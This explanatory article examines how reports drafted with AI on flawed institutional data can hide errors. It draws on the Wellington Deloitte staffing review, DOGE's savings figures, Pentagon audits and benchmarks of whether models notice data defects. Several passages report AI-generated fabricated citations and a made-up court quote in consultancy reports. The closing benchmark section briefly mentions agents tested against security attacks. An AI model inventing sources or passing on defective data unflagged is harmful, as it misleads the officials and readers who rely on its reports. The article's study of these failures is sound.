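# AI-Written Reports Built on Unreliable Institutional Data: How Errors Get Hidden and What Should Be Disclosed

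## How a finished report can hide bad data

Institutional data are the records an organisation keeps to do its work, such as payrolls, case files, ledgers and patient records. Many of these records are wrong, out of date or incomplete. Governments, hospitals, banks and companies turn them into reports, and many now use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write fluently, for part of this work. For example, someone gives the model a spreadsheet of staff numbers, and it returns a finished document with headings, findings and recommendations.

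Even when a language model makes nothing up, its report may hide errors in the data it was given. Someone who works through a bad payroll by hand tends to leave signs of trouble that a reader can notice, such as a blank cell, a question mark, or a paragraph that is plainly thinner than those around it. If a model writes with the same confidence about good and bad figures, the reader gets the bad figures without those signs. This is a hypothesis, and not an obviously true one, since people also write smooth reports from bad data.

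A source defect is an error, gap or stale value that is already in the data before anyone writes a report, such as a payroll entry for someone who left in March. A fabrication is content that the model invents, such as a reference to a study that does not exist, and it can appear even when the data are sound. Most source defects, such as a misspelled job title in a staffing review, do no harm. A material defect is one large enough to change a conclusion or a decision, such as two hundred phantom employees in the same review.

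Masking occurs when the way a report was produced or presented makes readers less likely to learn of a source defect. An example of masking therefore requires both a buried error and evidence that readers would have been more likely to find out about it if the report had been prepared differently. Single cases almost never provide that evidence, but they are still the best way to see what a source defect looks like once it has passed into finished prose.

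### The Wellington staffing report

In August 2025 Matt Prosser, the new chief executive of Wellington City Council in New Zealand, commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review how the council worked and where it could save money. The review cost NZ$435,000, and the council released the report, *Future Fit Pōneke*, on 25 November. According to RNZ's *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff* (2025), Deloitte found possible savings of up to $79 million over three years and concluded that the council had 330 more staff than it should. Cutting those jobs would shrink the workforce by 18.5 percent and save $33.9 million on average.

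Deloitte reached the 330 by looking at full-time employees per 1,000 households. Over the following months, the inputs turned out to be bad. The fullest public account is IT Brief New Zealand's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026), a reprint of an RNZ story that draws on a paper for a council meeting in late August 2026. Deloitte had double-counted current employees with vacant roles, so the total included vacant roles as people. It had used employment figures that were three years old and costed every employee at a full-time salary, whatever hours they worked. It had also assumed that any role with "project" in the title duplicated another job. The council said staffing expenses were overstated by $21.5 million and called the assumptions behind the 330 "inherently flawed". Its reworked figure was 284, which still left other possibly wrong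 assumptions uncorrected.

A small error in the headcount can cause a much larger percentage error in the estimate of excess staff. If 330 posts are 18.5 percent of the workforce, Deloitte was working with a total of about 1,784 staff and a benchmark that allowed about 1,454. The excess is the difference between the two, so each vacancy counted as a person adds one to it. If the entire correction from 330 to 284 came out of the headcount, the error of 46 was under 3 percent of the total, which few people would spot by looking at it, but 14 percent of the reported excess. This is a reconstruction from the published figures, and the council's own working may have been different. A reader who saw only the finished sentence, "330 more staff than it should have", would have no reason to suspect the subtraction.

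Some of these mistakes came from Deloitte rather than from its source data. The "project" rule was an assumption Deloitte brought to the data, and the full-time costing probably was too. If the council's file marked vacancies clearly, Deloitte misread a good record, but if the file mixed them in with filled posts, the record itself was at fault. Only the three-year-old figures are clearly a source defect. In September 2026 the Taxpayers' Union's *Taxpayer Update*, the newsletter of a New Zealand lobby group for lower taxes, explained that some of Deloitte's staffing numbers came from the 2021 to 2023 editions of the group's league tables of local councils. The group had got those numbers from Wellington City Council itself, through official information requests, so the council paid for a review that rested partly on its own old figures, taken from the group's website.

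The lobby group stands by its data and says Deloitte "didn't even check the dates". No one has shown that the figures were wrong for the years they described, but they were out of date for a review of the present workforce. Only the date could have warned an analyst of this. A date is metadata, or information about a value, and it is easily lost when someone copies a number from a dated table into a new document, where the number looks current.

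The two sides in Wellington disagree about whether the defects were material, and each has a point. The Taxpayers' Union argues that about 280 excess jobs is still a great many, so the errors are no reason to keep every post. Correcting the figure from 330 to 284 may not change a decision about whether to cut jobs, but 46 livelihoods depend on it when the decision is how many people to dismiss. The figure of 284 is also provisional.

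The $21.5 million is harder to weigh because accounts of it differ. RNZ describes it as an overstatement of staffing expenses, while the Taxpayers' Union describes it as an overstatement of potential savings. Overstating staffing expenses by that amount would inflate the savings from an 18.5 percent cut by about $4 million, if savings scale with expenses. An overstatement of the savings themselves would, if it applies to the $33.9 million, remove well over half of them. RNZ's reading is safer because RNZ was working from the council paper, and the Taxpayers' Union is an advocate in the dispute.

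Deloitte did include a warning. On the day of release, Duane Leo, national secretary of the Public Service Association (PSA), the union for council workers, said the fine print told readers to validate the assumptions and not to rely on them for decisions (Inside Government, *Wellington City Council releases Deloitte report*, 2025). Prosser called the report a "diagnostic snapshot" that the council still had to test. This counts in favour of both Deloitte and the council. But such a general warning would fit almost any consultant's report. It did not tell readers that the headcount included vacancies or that some of the figures dated from 2021 to 2023, so a council officer who took it seriously would not have known what to check first.

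Leo was a hostile, well-informed reader with every reason to look for faults in the report. Leo called it a "flimsy PowerPoint presentation" and objected that the benchmark ignored services that many other councils do not provide, such as social housing, and ignored the 22,000 extra people who come into the city each day for work. A reader can make those criticisms of the method from the report alone. Leo did not mention vacancies or old figures. To find those, somebody had to compare Deloitte's numbers with the council's own staff records, and the council meeting did not receive a paper with a corrected total until about nine months after the release.

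Meanwhile, in March 2026, the Taxpayers' Union (2026) cited *Future Fit Pōneke* without the warning, saying it had found up to $37 million in savings from fewer managers, less duplication and more automation. The lobby group says it had "absolutely no idea" its own tables had gone into the report. It is not clear that the $37 million figure depended on those tables. Even so, a councillor who read the group's tables and then its quotation of Deloitte's report could easily have taken them for two independent sources that agreed.

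A smaller loss happened on the first day, when RNZ's news story gave an estimate from the report as a plain fact about Wellington City Council. Deloitte's page on contracts said "WCC staff estimate only ~20% of contracts are tracked" in the central system, according to a line the council later quoted in answer to an information request. Only the words "staff estimate" and the "~" showed that the number was uncertain, and a human journalist working in the ordinary way left out both in a single retelling. The figure also belongs to the part of the report that its critics still respect. Andrew Little, the mayor, dismissed most of the document as "a waste of time" but singled out its finding on contract management as useful.

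It is unclear how much AI contributed to the errors. In late August 2026 a Deloitte spokesperson said that the firm uses AI-enabled tools "where appropriate", that a human has to sign off any analysis, findings and conclusions, and that the firm was satisfied with the conclusions. In a radio interview on 1 September, Little said that "large chunks" of the report were "written by AI", but did not say which chunks or how the mayor knew. Both statements could be true. A model could have drafted most of the text around numbers that a person had already got wrong, or it could have copied the old league tables from the web and a person could have signed off the result without checking it. No public evidence shows that AI caused any of the errors, all of which are kinds of mistakes that overworked analysts also make without AI.

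That uncertainty has also disappeared from public debate. Within a week of the interview, the PSA's *Wellington City Council job cuts a short-sighted hit to the capital* (2026) called the document "an AI-penned report", and the Taxpayers' Union, which rarely agrees with the PSA, was writing about "Deloitte's AI fail". The PSA's statement was about a separate decision to cut a net 47 jobs. According to the PSA, the council justified that decision on budget grounds, and there is no sign that the 330 drove it.

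The Wellington case shows that outdated figures can get past a prestigious firm and a human sign-off and be published as a definite number. It can't show that AI hid the problem, because nobody knows what the model did and there is no human-written report based on the same data for comparison.

### Reports with invented citations

Two other Deloitte reports, one in Australia and one in Canada, are often mentioned alongside Wellington, but they failed in a different way. Deloitte wrote a A$440,000 welfare report for the Australian government that contained fake citations, false footnotes and a made-up court quote, according to TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI*. The firm admitted using generative AI and returned part of its fee. Correspondence released later showed that it had not at first told the department that AI was behind the errors,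 and had then wrongly claimed to have done so, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*.

The Canadian case was a 526-page staffing plan for the health service of Newfoundland and Labrador. The Independent reported that the plan cost C$1.6 million. According to a later summary in Canadian Accountant, the outlet also found at least four citations that appeared to be AI-generated and referred to works that did not exist. Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations* reported that the firm acknowledged the citations were wrong but stood by the plan, and that the province asked it to check its work. The health department has also stood by the plan.

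An outsider can catch a fabrication of this sort by searching for the cited study and failing to find it. The Wellington figures would have passed the same test, because the league tables exist, the Taxpayers' Union published them, and the numbers came from the council. To catch the error, a checker would have had to ask whether a genuine source was the right one for the purpose, and then have had access to a newer payroll. A firm could eliminate fabrication and still deliver the 330, so the invented-citation scandals are little guide to how often bad institutional data go unnoticed.

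A fake footnote is good evidence that nobody checked the footnotes, and it is a fair reason to trust the rest of the document less. But it does not show that the staffing data in the Newfoundland plan were wrong.

### The chance that a defect stays hidden

For a reader to be left in the dark about a source defect, several things have to go wrong in turn. The data must contain a material defect. The analyst, whether a person or a model, must either miss it or notice it and leave it out of the report. Then the reader must fail to catch it unaided. Putting a probability on each step gives the chance that a report hides a material defect:

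*d*(1 − *nr*)(1 − *c*)

Here *d* is the chance that the data contain a material defect, *n* is the chance that the analyst notices it, *r* is the chance that a noticed defect gets into the report, and *c* is the chance that a reader catches a defect the report omits. The chance that a defect is both noticed and reported is *nr*, so the chance that the report omits it is 1 − *nr*.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. It uses 1,000 reports, and *d* is 0.2 for both the human analyst and the AI because the payroll data is equally bad whoever reads it. The human analyst has *n* = 0.5, *r* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.3. The AI has *n* = 0.6, *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.15, so it is better at noticing defects but worse at reporting them, and readers check its reports less well.

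| Out of 1,000 reports | Human analyst | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a material defect | 200 | 200 |
| Analyst notices it | 100 | 120 |
| Analyst notices and reports it | 80 | 60 |
| Report is silent about it | 120 | 140 |
| Reader catches it anyway | 36 | 21 |
| Defect stays hidden | 84 | 119 |

The human analyst hides a material defect in 8.4 percent of reports and the AI in 11.9 percent, although the AI noticed more defects. Among the 200 defective reports, the reader's chance of learning about the defect falls from 58 percent with the human analyst to 40.5 percent with the AI. This drop of 17.5 percentage points is the masking, as defined above. It does not depend on the quality of the data, *d*, but *d* affects how much the masking matters, because even severe masking hides few defects when records are nearly always right.

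In this example, a cleverer model alone would not solve the problem. If the AI noticed every defect (*n* = 1) and the other numbers stayed the same, it would still hide 8.5 percent, slightly more than the human, who misses half of the defects. Noticing a defect helps only if the AI also reports it, which is why the formula multiplies *n* by *r*. If *n* stayed at 0.6 and the AI's *r* rose to the human's 0.8, the hidden share would fall to 8.8 percent. If readers also checked the AI's reports as well as they check the human's, it would fall to 7.3 percent, less than the human's share. These results are not findings about real systems. With other inputs the AI easily does better than the human, and much of the disagreement over AI-written reports is about the true values of *n*, *r* and *c*.

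Those values can't be estimated from public scandals, because a reader eventually caught something in every case that reached a newspaper, so the sample excludes defects that stay hidden. In the Wellington case, nobody outside Deloitte can say whether an analyst noticed the vacancies and kept quiet or never noticed them. Even *c* is ambiguous there, because somebody did catch the errors, but only months after release. That would have been too late to count if the council had acted on the 330 in its first three months.

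The formula treats each report as having at most one defect. It also doesn't count false alarms, so a useless report that cast doubt on every figure would get a perfect score. The formula's largest simplification is the assumption that readers heed every disclosed defect, when they may well not. If readers ignore half of the disclosed defects, the share of reports with a hidden or ignored defect is 12.4 percent for the human analyst and 14.9 percent for the AI. Both shares are higher than before, but the gap between them narrows from 3.5 percentage points to 2.5. It narrows because the human analyst discloses more defects, so more of the human's warnings are ignored.

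## What auditors find in institutional records

How many errors a well-written report can hide depends first on how often the records behind it are wrong. The worked example above used an invented error rate of one in five. Auditors are well placed to supply real figures because they compare records with the things the records describe. They have found serious defects in the records of some very large institutions, but they rarely set out to measure an error rate, and no single rate applies to all institutional data.

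### How an auditor tests data

*Assessing Data Reliability* (2019) is a good public description of the work. It is a guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO asks whether data are accurate (the recorded values match the facts), complete (the relevant records and fields are present and filled in), and fit for the purpose (they measure what the auditor wants to know). The three-year-old staff figures in Wellington were unfit for the purpose, even if they were accurate for their own year.

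GAO auditors decide whether particular fields are reliable enough to support a particular finding, rather than certifying a whole database. The same payroll data might be good enough for estimating a department's wage bill but useless for counting its vacancies. GAO accepts errors if they are too small to make a reasonable person who knew about them doubt the conclusion. If a finding depends on a figure, auditors must check it even when they name the source, and even when it is a single total copied from someone else's published report.

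Auditors usually start with interviews and the data system's documentation. They then test the file by comparing the number of records with the agency's total and looking for missing values, duplicates, implausible amounts and dates in an impossible order. A language model with access to the file could run these tests too. But the tests only catch defects that are visible in the file, so they can miss a payroll entry for someone who left in March if it has a valid name, an ordinary salary and a unique staff number.

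To catch that entry, the auditor has to compare the file with something outside it, which GAO calls tracing to and from source documents. Tracing payroll entries back to personnel files finds people who should not be on the payroll. To find employees who are missing from the payroll, the auditor has to start from the personnel files, because a sample drawn only from the payroll will never include them, however large it is.

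A random sample also gives an estimated error rate for the whole file. Suppose an auditor traces 200 random entries from a payroll of 10,000 to their source documents and finds 10 wrong. The estimated error rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 3 points, so the file probably contains between 200 and 800 bad entries. The auditor can identify only the ten found in the sample. Tracing may be impossible because someone has destroyed the documents or because staff typed the data straight into the system without creating any.

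At the end, the auditor concludes that the data are sufficiently reliable for the purpose, that they are not, or that their reliability is undetermined. Reliability is undetermined when the auditor can't get enough evidence, for instance because an agency has deleted the original files. Data with known problems may still be usable if the auditor states the result less precisely. GAO's examples include "about 100,000 students" and "at least $430,000 in spending".

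### The Pentagon's accounts

The US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, is a very large institution whose financial records are of undetermined reliability. In November 2026 it failed its annual financial audit for the ninth year in a row, according to *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Auditors first examined the whole department in 2018, and GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2026) confirms that it has never received a clean opinion, the auditor's statement that accounts are fairly presented. The inspector general's *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026) explains that the department is so large that the US government's consolidated accounts can't get a clean opinion until the department does.

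The inspector general issued a disclaimer of opinion on the department's financial statements for fiscal year 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means that the auditor expresses no opinion, for example because the financial systems can't produce enough evidence. An auditor who concludes that the statements are wrong issues an adverse opinion instead, so saying that the department "failed" its audit gives the wrong impression. The auditors could not tell whether the department's figure of $4.7 trillion in assets was too high, too low or about right.

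The inspector general's 2025 audit identified 26 material weaknesses across the department. A material weakness is a gap in an organisation's checks that makes undetected errors more likely, and it can exist without any error. Auditors also issued 2,485 notices of findings and recommendations to the department's separately audited parts, 427 fewer than the year before. These notices describe deficiencies in the department's accounting practices, so their total is not a count of wrong figures.

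Some of the findings, though, are plainly defects in the records themselves. The department had not entered certain assets into its official property systems, including some from the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which builds the F-35 aircraft. Because missing assets don't leave blank cells, a person or a model adding up the assets in those systems would get a precise total with no sign that anything was absent. They would notice the gap only if they knew about the aircraft parts from another source.

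The Pentagon failed its audit as a whole, but results varied among its parts. Of the 21 parts that received their own opinions in 2025, 11 got a clean one, one got a qualified opinion, meaning that the problems were major but confined to one area, and nine got disclaimers. The overall failure is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular Pentagon ledger is reliable.

Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's chief financial officer, told Reuters that 14 of the department's 25 parts had passed for fiscal year 2026 and that, for the first time, a majority of its assets, 56 percent, were "on clean opinions". Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026) carries the department's own announcement, which gives the same percentage but explains that it includes opinions expected in January and February 2027. In that version, Hurst says the department *will*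 have its majority by February. The forecast was therefore reported as a result on the day it was released, without any involvement of AI.

The department runs about 149 financial management systems, parts of which run on 50-year-old code. To avoid the oldest ones, officials drew samples for the 2026 audit from 61 core systems on a newer cloud platform. They also use AI tools from Palantir and xAI to automate reconciliations, which match one set of records against another. Hurst says AI lets auditors test more data, which should expose more wrong entries. It will help less with finding assets that nobody ever entered, because someone still has to go to the warehouse and count them.

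### The DOGE savings website

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that President Trump created in January 2025 and Elon Musk first led, published neat savings figures that rested on unsupported records. The "Wall of Receipts" on its website listed contracts, grants and leases that DOGE said the government had ended, with a savings figure for each. By July 2026 the page showed 29,591 of them and total savings of $110 billion. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), published that August, compared the list with the government's own databases.

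The easiest error to find was in the leases. The page gave total savings of $113 million for 264 leases, but the individual entries added up to $53.5 million. Finding the other lease errors required outside records. The government had begun ending 108 of the leases before DOGE existed, and 44 were still active, generally because agencies had asked to keep the space. GAO put the savings at $31.8 million, or 28 percent of the page's total, without subtracting the cost of moving.

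The contracts involved far more money, about $61 billion. DOGE said it calculated savings by subtracting the money already committed to a contract from the contract's total value. Total value includes options that the government may never use, so lowering it saves money only if the government would otherwise have spent that much. GAO found that DOGE had followed this method for 27.5 percent of the reported contract savings. For another 60.7 percent, DOGE had either used a different calculation or left no way to tell what it had done. The rest came from contracts that GAO could not identify.

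DOGE also described every contract on the list as terminated, but contracts that the government had wholly or partly terminated accounted for only 43.2 percent of the reported savings. DOGE claimed more than $1.7 billion in savings from one contract for computer support at military medical facilities, although it had agreed with Defense officials to leave the contract alone.

GAO examined 21 contracts for which DOGE had reported $7.5 billion in savings. It found that agencies had withdrawn $77.8 million of committed money from them, about 1 percent of the reported savings. But $50.2 million of that came from a single contract for COVID-19 testing support, on which DOGE had reported no savings. Withdrawals from the 17 contracts with reported savings were about $27.6 million, less than half a percent of the amount reported. These percentages may understate the savings, because agencies also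 lowered spending limits by billions of dollars, and some of those cuts may prevent later spending.

In its audit, GAO could not verify how DOGE had calculated 96 percent of its reported grant savings. DOGE's formula requires a total value for each grant, which the government's spending database does not contain, so nobody outside DOGE could repeat the calculation. The figure applies only to grants, and it doesn't mean that 96 percent of the savings were false.

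The records GAO used for comparison also had defects. State Department officials told the auditors that, after staff cuts at the US Agency for International Development, several thousand of its ended contracts were never updated in the federal contract database. Some contracts that looked active had therefore ended. When GAO excluded that agency's contracts, contracts with no termination still accounted for 39 percent of all reported contract savings, so the finding holds. GAO has also previously reported quality problems in the spending database. It judged both databases reliable enough to determine how DOGE had estimated its savings, which is a narrower task than establishing the true savings.

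DOGE warned readers on its website that the list was only a subset of terminations and might not match government databases, and it gave the date of the last update. It didn't mention the costs of ending a contract or that it had used several methods. DOGE never answered GAO's questions, so it is unclear whether it knew about the problems. Two Democratic senators had asked for the audit, and one, Gary Peters, called DOGE's effort slapdash and deceptive, according to Associated Press' *DOGE overstated savings on U.S. federal 'receipts' website, auditors find* (2026). GAO's evidence supports "slapdash" much better than "deceptive", because DOGE probably wouldn't have listed zero savings for the COVID-19 contract if it only wanted to inflate its total.

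GAO attributes none of these errors to AI. DOGE did use AI earlier, to choose what to cut. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE engineer, built a tool on older OpenAI models to pick out "munchable" contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. ProPublica obtained the code and found that the tool had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The right values were available in public databases, but the tool gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. Lavingia said department staff later corrected the errors and no contract ended without human review. DOGE also ran 1,163 humanities grants through ChatGPT to look for diversity-related content. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 and that only 42 were kept.

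None of this shows that AI produced the savings figures on the website, but the $34 million values show how a model's mistake can become a defect in the source data. The contracts were correct, but the model misread them. If someone had saved the results as a table and asked for a report, the wrong values would already have been in the data, and the writer, human or model, would have had no particular reason to doubt them.

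### What companies say about their own data

Company reports have no equivalent of GAO's published audits of public data, so the evidence is weaker. A 2026 Workiva survey asked finance, legal, risk and sustainability professionals about AI in corporate reporting. According to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*, 26 percent of executives said internal audits of AI use had found errors that had already reached investors, other outsiders or the board. Only 11 percent said their organisation's data quality was sufficient for AI use, and 71 percent said poor data had at least moderately affected the use of AI in financial and sustainability reporting.

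Workiva sells reporting software, so it has a commercial interest in executives worrying about their data. The 26 percent is not an error rate, because a company with one bad figure in a year counts the same as a company with hundreds, and a company that never audits its use of AI has nothing to report. The question also combines source defects with fabrications. The denominator is uncertain because Associations Now's *Reports* attributes the 26 percent to respondents in general and gives a sample of more than 2,700 professionals, while FM magazine gives more than 2,000.

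In the same survey, about 84 percent of executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI outputs that appear in annual reports without human review. If the 11 percent describes the same executives, then at least 73 percent had this confidence without calling the underlying data sufficient. They may think the AI corrects for bad data, or they may have answered the two questions without connecting them. The 84 percent also includes executives who were only somewhat confident, which is a low bar.

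### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

How much errors in source data distort a report depends heavily on whether they run in the same direction. Take a payroll of 10,000 people in which each salary is typically off by $1,000. If the errors are random, meaning they are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, most of them cancel in the total. The typical error in the sum of *N* salaries is $1,000 × √*N*, which is $100,000 here, or $10 per employee. If every salary is $1,000 too high because someone loaded next year's pay scale, the error is $1,000 × *N*, or $10 million. With more employees, the random error per employee shrinks, but the systematic error stays at $1,000 each.

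Even when random errors cancel out in a total, individual employees' salaries can still be wrong. Random errors can also fail to cancel in totals when the data sort things into categories. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 posts are vacant, and clerks tick the wrong box for a random 1 percent of posts. On average, they record 99 filled posts as vacant and one vacant post as filled. The file then shows 198 vacancies, nearly twice the true number.

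Systematic errors often have ordinary causes. In *Data Does Not Lie — Until It Does*, an essay from the Public Health Foundation, Moran and McCarty (2026) argue that most bad data are accidental, though they give no figures for "most". They blame causes such as vague definitions and undocumented changes to a calculation. If someone changes a formula without recording it, for example, every later value can shift in the same direction. Such errors are harder to detect from the file alone than isolated mistakes. If every salary is $1,000 too high, none stands out the way a single salary with an extra zero would.

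Nearly all the DOGE lease errors raised the total, and so did the vacancies that Deloitte counted as people in Wellington. In neither case did the errors average out, as an analyst might assume they would in a large dataset.

### Why audited failures are not a random sample

Using these findings as a value for *d*, the chance that a report's data contain a material defect, would almost certainly overstate the problem, because auditors look where they expect problems. GAO advises more thorough checks when data are sensitive, likely to be widely quoted or important to a decision. It has listed the Pentagon's financial management as a high-risk area since 1995, according to its *DOD Fiscal Management*. In the DOGE audit, 25 of the 31 contracts GAO selected for closer review were from the top 10 percent of reported savings at their agencies, and GAO warns against generalising from them.

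Audits can greatly overstate how common defects are when auditors are more likely to examine defective systems than sound ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 record systems have a material defect, and auditors examine half of the defective systems but only 5 percent of the sound ones. They will examine 50 defective systems and 45 sound ones, so more than half of the audited systems will be defective, compared with one in ten overall.

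Selection can also work in the other direction. The US Agency for International Development did not respond to GAO's requests, so GAO did not review the agency's ten selected contracts as closely as the other 21. If the worst-kept records are the hardest to audit, they will tend to be missing from the findings. Many ordinary records, such as a small charity's volunteer list, may never be audited, and they could easily be worse than a federal ledger that hundreds of people check every year.

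Annual financial audits are less affected by the first bias, because most major US agencies must have one whether or not anyone suspects a problem. But each audit gives an opinion on a whole set of accounts, so neither a clean opinion nor a disclaimer establishes whether the job titles in one payroll table are right. An organisation that wants to know the error rate in its own payroll has to draw a random sample from it and trace each entry to its source.

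## Whether models notice defects in the data they are given

A model can only notice a defect if some evidence of it reaches the model. The chance of noticing, *n* in the formula above, ranged from zero to more than 80 percent in tests from 2025 and 2026. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers showed the model and told it to look for.

### Defects in the values and defects in the metadata

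Some defects are visible in the values themselves, such as a taxi fare of minus one dollar or a shift that ends before it starts. Others are visible only in the metadata. If a supplier has raised a unit price from $5 to $8, the old price still looks normal, and only its date could reveal that it is outdated. The old staff figures in Wellington were a defect of this kind.

The same defect can be visible in the values of one file but only in the metadata of another. If a file lists both the $5 price and the $8 price for the same product, a reader can see the contradiction without dates. If someone deletes the newer row, only the date can show that the remaining price is old. Some defects are visible in neither the values nor the metadata, such as a recently dated payroll entry for someone who left in March.

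Ordinary office work often removes metadata before a model reads the data. Someone may have shaded the doubtful cells of a spreadsheet yellow and typed "provisional" in a note under the table. Saving the sheet as a CSV file, a plain-text format that most analysis tools accept, removes the shading, and the note is lost when an analyst trims the file to its rows and columns. Joins, which combine tables by matching a shared field, can also lose dates. If an analyst joins October salaries to a March list of vacancies by post number, each row of the result mixes two dates and usually shows neither. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for data analysis, lists as a basic obstacle that raw files and spreadsheets give a model only part of what the data mean.

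Retrieval software, which looks up stored facts and passes the best matches to a model, can lose metadata too. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested several such systems on facts that had changed over time. One of them, Mem0, returns no dates for when a fact was valid. Another, Graphiti, marks outdated facts as invalid, but its default search does not use those marks. In a test on 150 facts, a model that read Graphiti's default results answered 59.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 89.3 percent when Murshed made the search put valid facts first.

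### Finding errors in a table

The best-known test of whether models notice visible defects is *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from real public tables. Data science experts supplied clean tables and 53 questions about them, on subjects such as nurses' pay and taxi fares. Other experts then wrote programs that damage a table in one of five ways: deleting values, inserting placeholders such as 9999, adding implausible extremes, mixing formats, or making cells contradict each other. The programs alter at most 10 percent of the rows, and any calculation that ignores the damage fails or gives the wrong answer. Varying the size of the tables produced 2,980 table-question pairs, some undamaged for comparison.

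Gu and colleagues illustrate the damage with a small table of taxi rides. This is the version with bad values, with the columns rearranged and the date, which is the same for every ride, left out:

| Ride | Fare ($) | Miles | Pickup | Drop-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18.50 | 5.3 | 08:15 | 08:45 |
| Second | 25.00 | 8.2 | 14:30 | 99:99 |
| Third | −1.00 | 7.0 | 14:50 | 15:40 |

In the original, the second ride ended at 15:10 and the third cost $28.75. Suppose the question is the average fare per mile, calculated as the mean of the three rides' rates. The answer is $3.55 with the original table and $2.13 if the calculation accepts the fare of −$1.00. A careful analyst would drop the third ride, because its real fare can't be worked out from the table, and would get $3.27. The impossible drop-off time doesn't affect this calculation.

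RADAR compares the model's answer with the result from a repaired table, so an answer like $3.27 counts as correct although it isn't the true average. It also scores only the answer, so a model that drops a bad row gets full marks whether or not it reports doing so.

OpenAI's o4-mini, released in 2025, was the strongest model in the study. When it could run code, it answered every question about a clean table correctly. On damaged tables, it scored 83.3 percent for extreme values, 79.2 for mixed formats, 54.7 for bad values, 50.9 for missing values and 41.1 for contradictions.

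Gu and colleagues summarise this as a drop of 59 percent, which is o4-mini's fall from 100 to 41.1 on contradictions alone, its worst result. Its simple average over the five kinds of damage is about 62 percent correct, a fall of 38 points. Because o4-mini started at 100, its fall is the same in percentage points as in relative terms. The two measures differ for other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.9 to 44.6 on contradictions, which is 40 points but 47 percent.

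These scores are an imperfect measure of whether models notice defects. The instructions named all five kinds of damage and told the models to correct or discard flawed data, which probably raised the scores above what an ordinary request would get. But a model that gave a wrong answer may still have found the error and repaired it badly.

Models get many RADAR questions wrong because they don't know what to do about an error, even when they know where it is. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, had people locate the relevant errors in 154 RADAR tables, then gave three newer models three versions of each table: damaged, with the errors marked, and with the errors repaired. With code, the models answered 25 to 47 percent of questions correctly on the damaged tables, 34 to 58 percent on the marked ones and 93 to 98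 percent on the repaired ones. The gain from marking could be due to chance. Being unable to repair an error matters less for a report than for a calculation, because a writer who can't repair a figure can still warn readers about it.

Zhang and colleagues also asked models to list the rows with errors that could affect the answer. Without code, the three models found every such row in 44 to 61 percent of cases when the bad rows were near the top of the table, and in 59 to 73 percent when they were near the bottom. Only the order of the rows differed, so a model might miss an error in a payroll sorted by surname but find it when the same payroll is sorted by salary. Letting the models run code reduced the effect of row order.

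One remedy is to shuffle the rows and check again. Qwen Plus found all the bad rows in 78.7 percent of cases with five passes over shuffled tables, compared with 58.9 percent with five passes in the original order. But the shuffled passes also raised false alarms in 10 of the 13 tables that had no relevant error. Readers would soon learn to ignore these alarms if a report included every one.

### Newer models and more pointed questions

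Newer models do not always do better on RADAR. Zhang and colleagues ran five of them, with code, on a standard subset of 313 pairs that includes clean tables, and scores ranged from 32.6 percent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 59.7 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. o4-mini's published scores work out to about 68 percent on the same mix of tables. This is weak evidence about the best current systems, because none of the five was among the strongest models of 2026 and small differences in set-up could account for part of the gap. Shuffled checks combined with detailed instructions for handling errors raised the five scores by 3.8 to 18.5 points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

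Stronger models have done well when asked directly about a problem. In *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted data-quality problems in tables of 1,000 rows and questioned six models about them. The models, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could run code. They answered 83.8 percent of the questions correctly, and individual scores ranged from 77.6 to 86.8 percent.

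The questions contained strong hints, though. One stated that a certain number of rows had values that were unusual given their other features, and asked which rows they were. Another said that a yes-or-no column already marked some records for review, and asked for the column's name. A manager who asks for a summary of the payroll gives no such hints. For defects of these kinds, 83.8 percent is probably closer to an upper limit on *n* than to its value in everyday report writing.

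Organisations can also build checks into the software around the model. *Fail Loudly* (2026) describes a system that inspects the source data and tests each transformation as the analysis runs. Unflagged errors made up 28.1 percent of the results it delivered, compared with 41.8 percent for a rival system. These errors include wrong calculations and fabrications as well as source defects, so the improvement can't all be attributed to better detection of defects in the data.

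### Faulty results from tools

Many models now work as agents, which fetch their own data by calling tools such as databases and search engines. A tool that crashes returns an error message, but one that returns last year's figure appears to have worked. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, July 2026) tests both kinds of fault by recording an agent's run with working tools, then replaying it with one tool result changed. Any new mistake should be due to that change.

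They wrote or adapted 120 scenarios: 40 with failing tools, 40 with faulty data and 40 with security attacks. The faulty data were stale, contradictory, off-topic or empty. To pass a stale-data scenario, for example, an agent had to flag that the figure might be out of date. The table shows how many scenarios out of 40 each agent passed.

| Agent | Failing tools | Faulty data | Security attacks |
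|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, first set-up | 40 | 19 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, second set-up | 40 | 19 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 |

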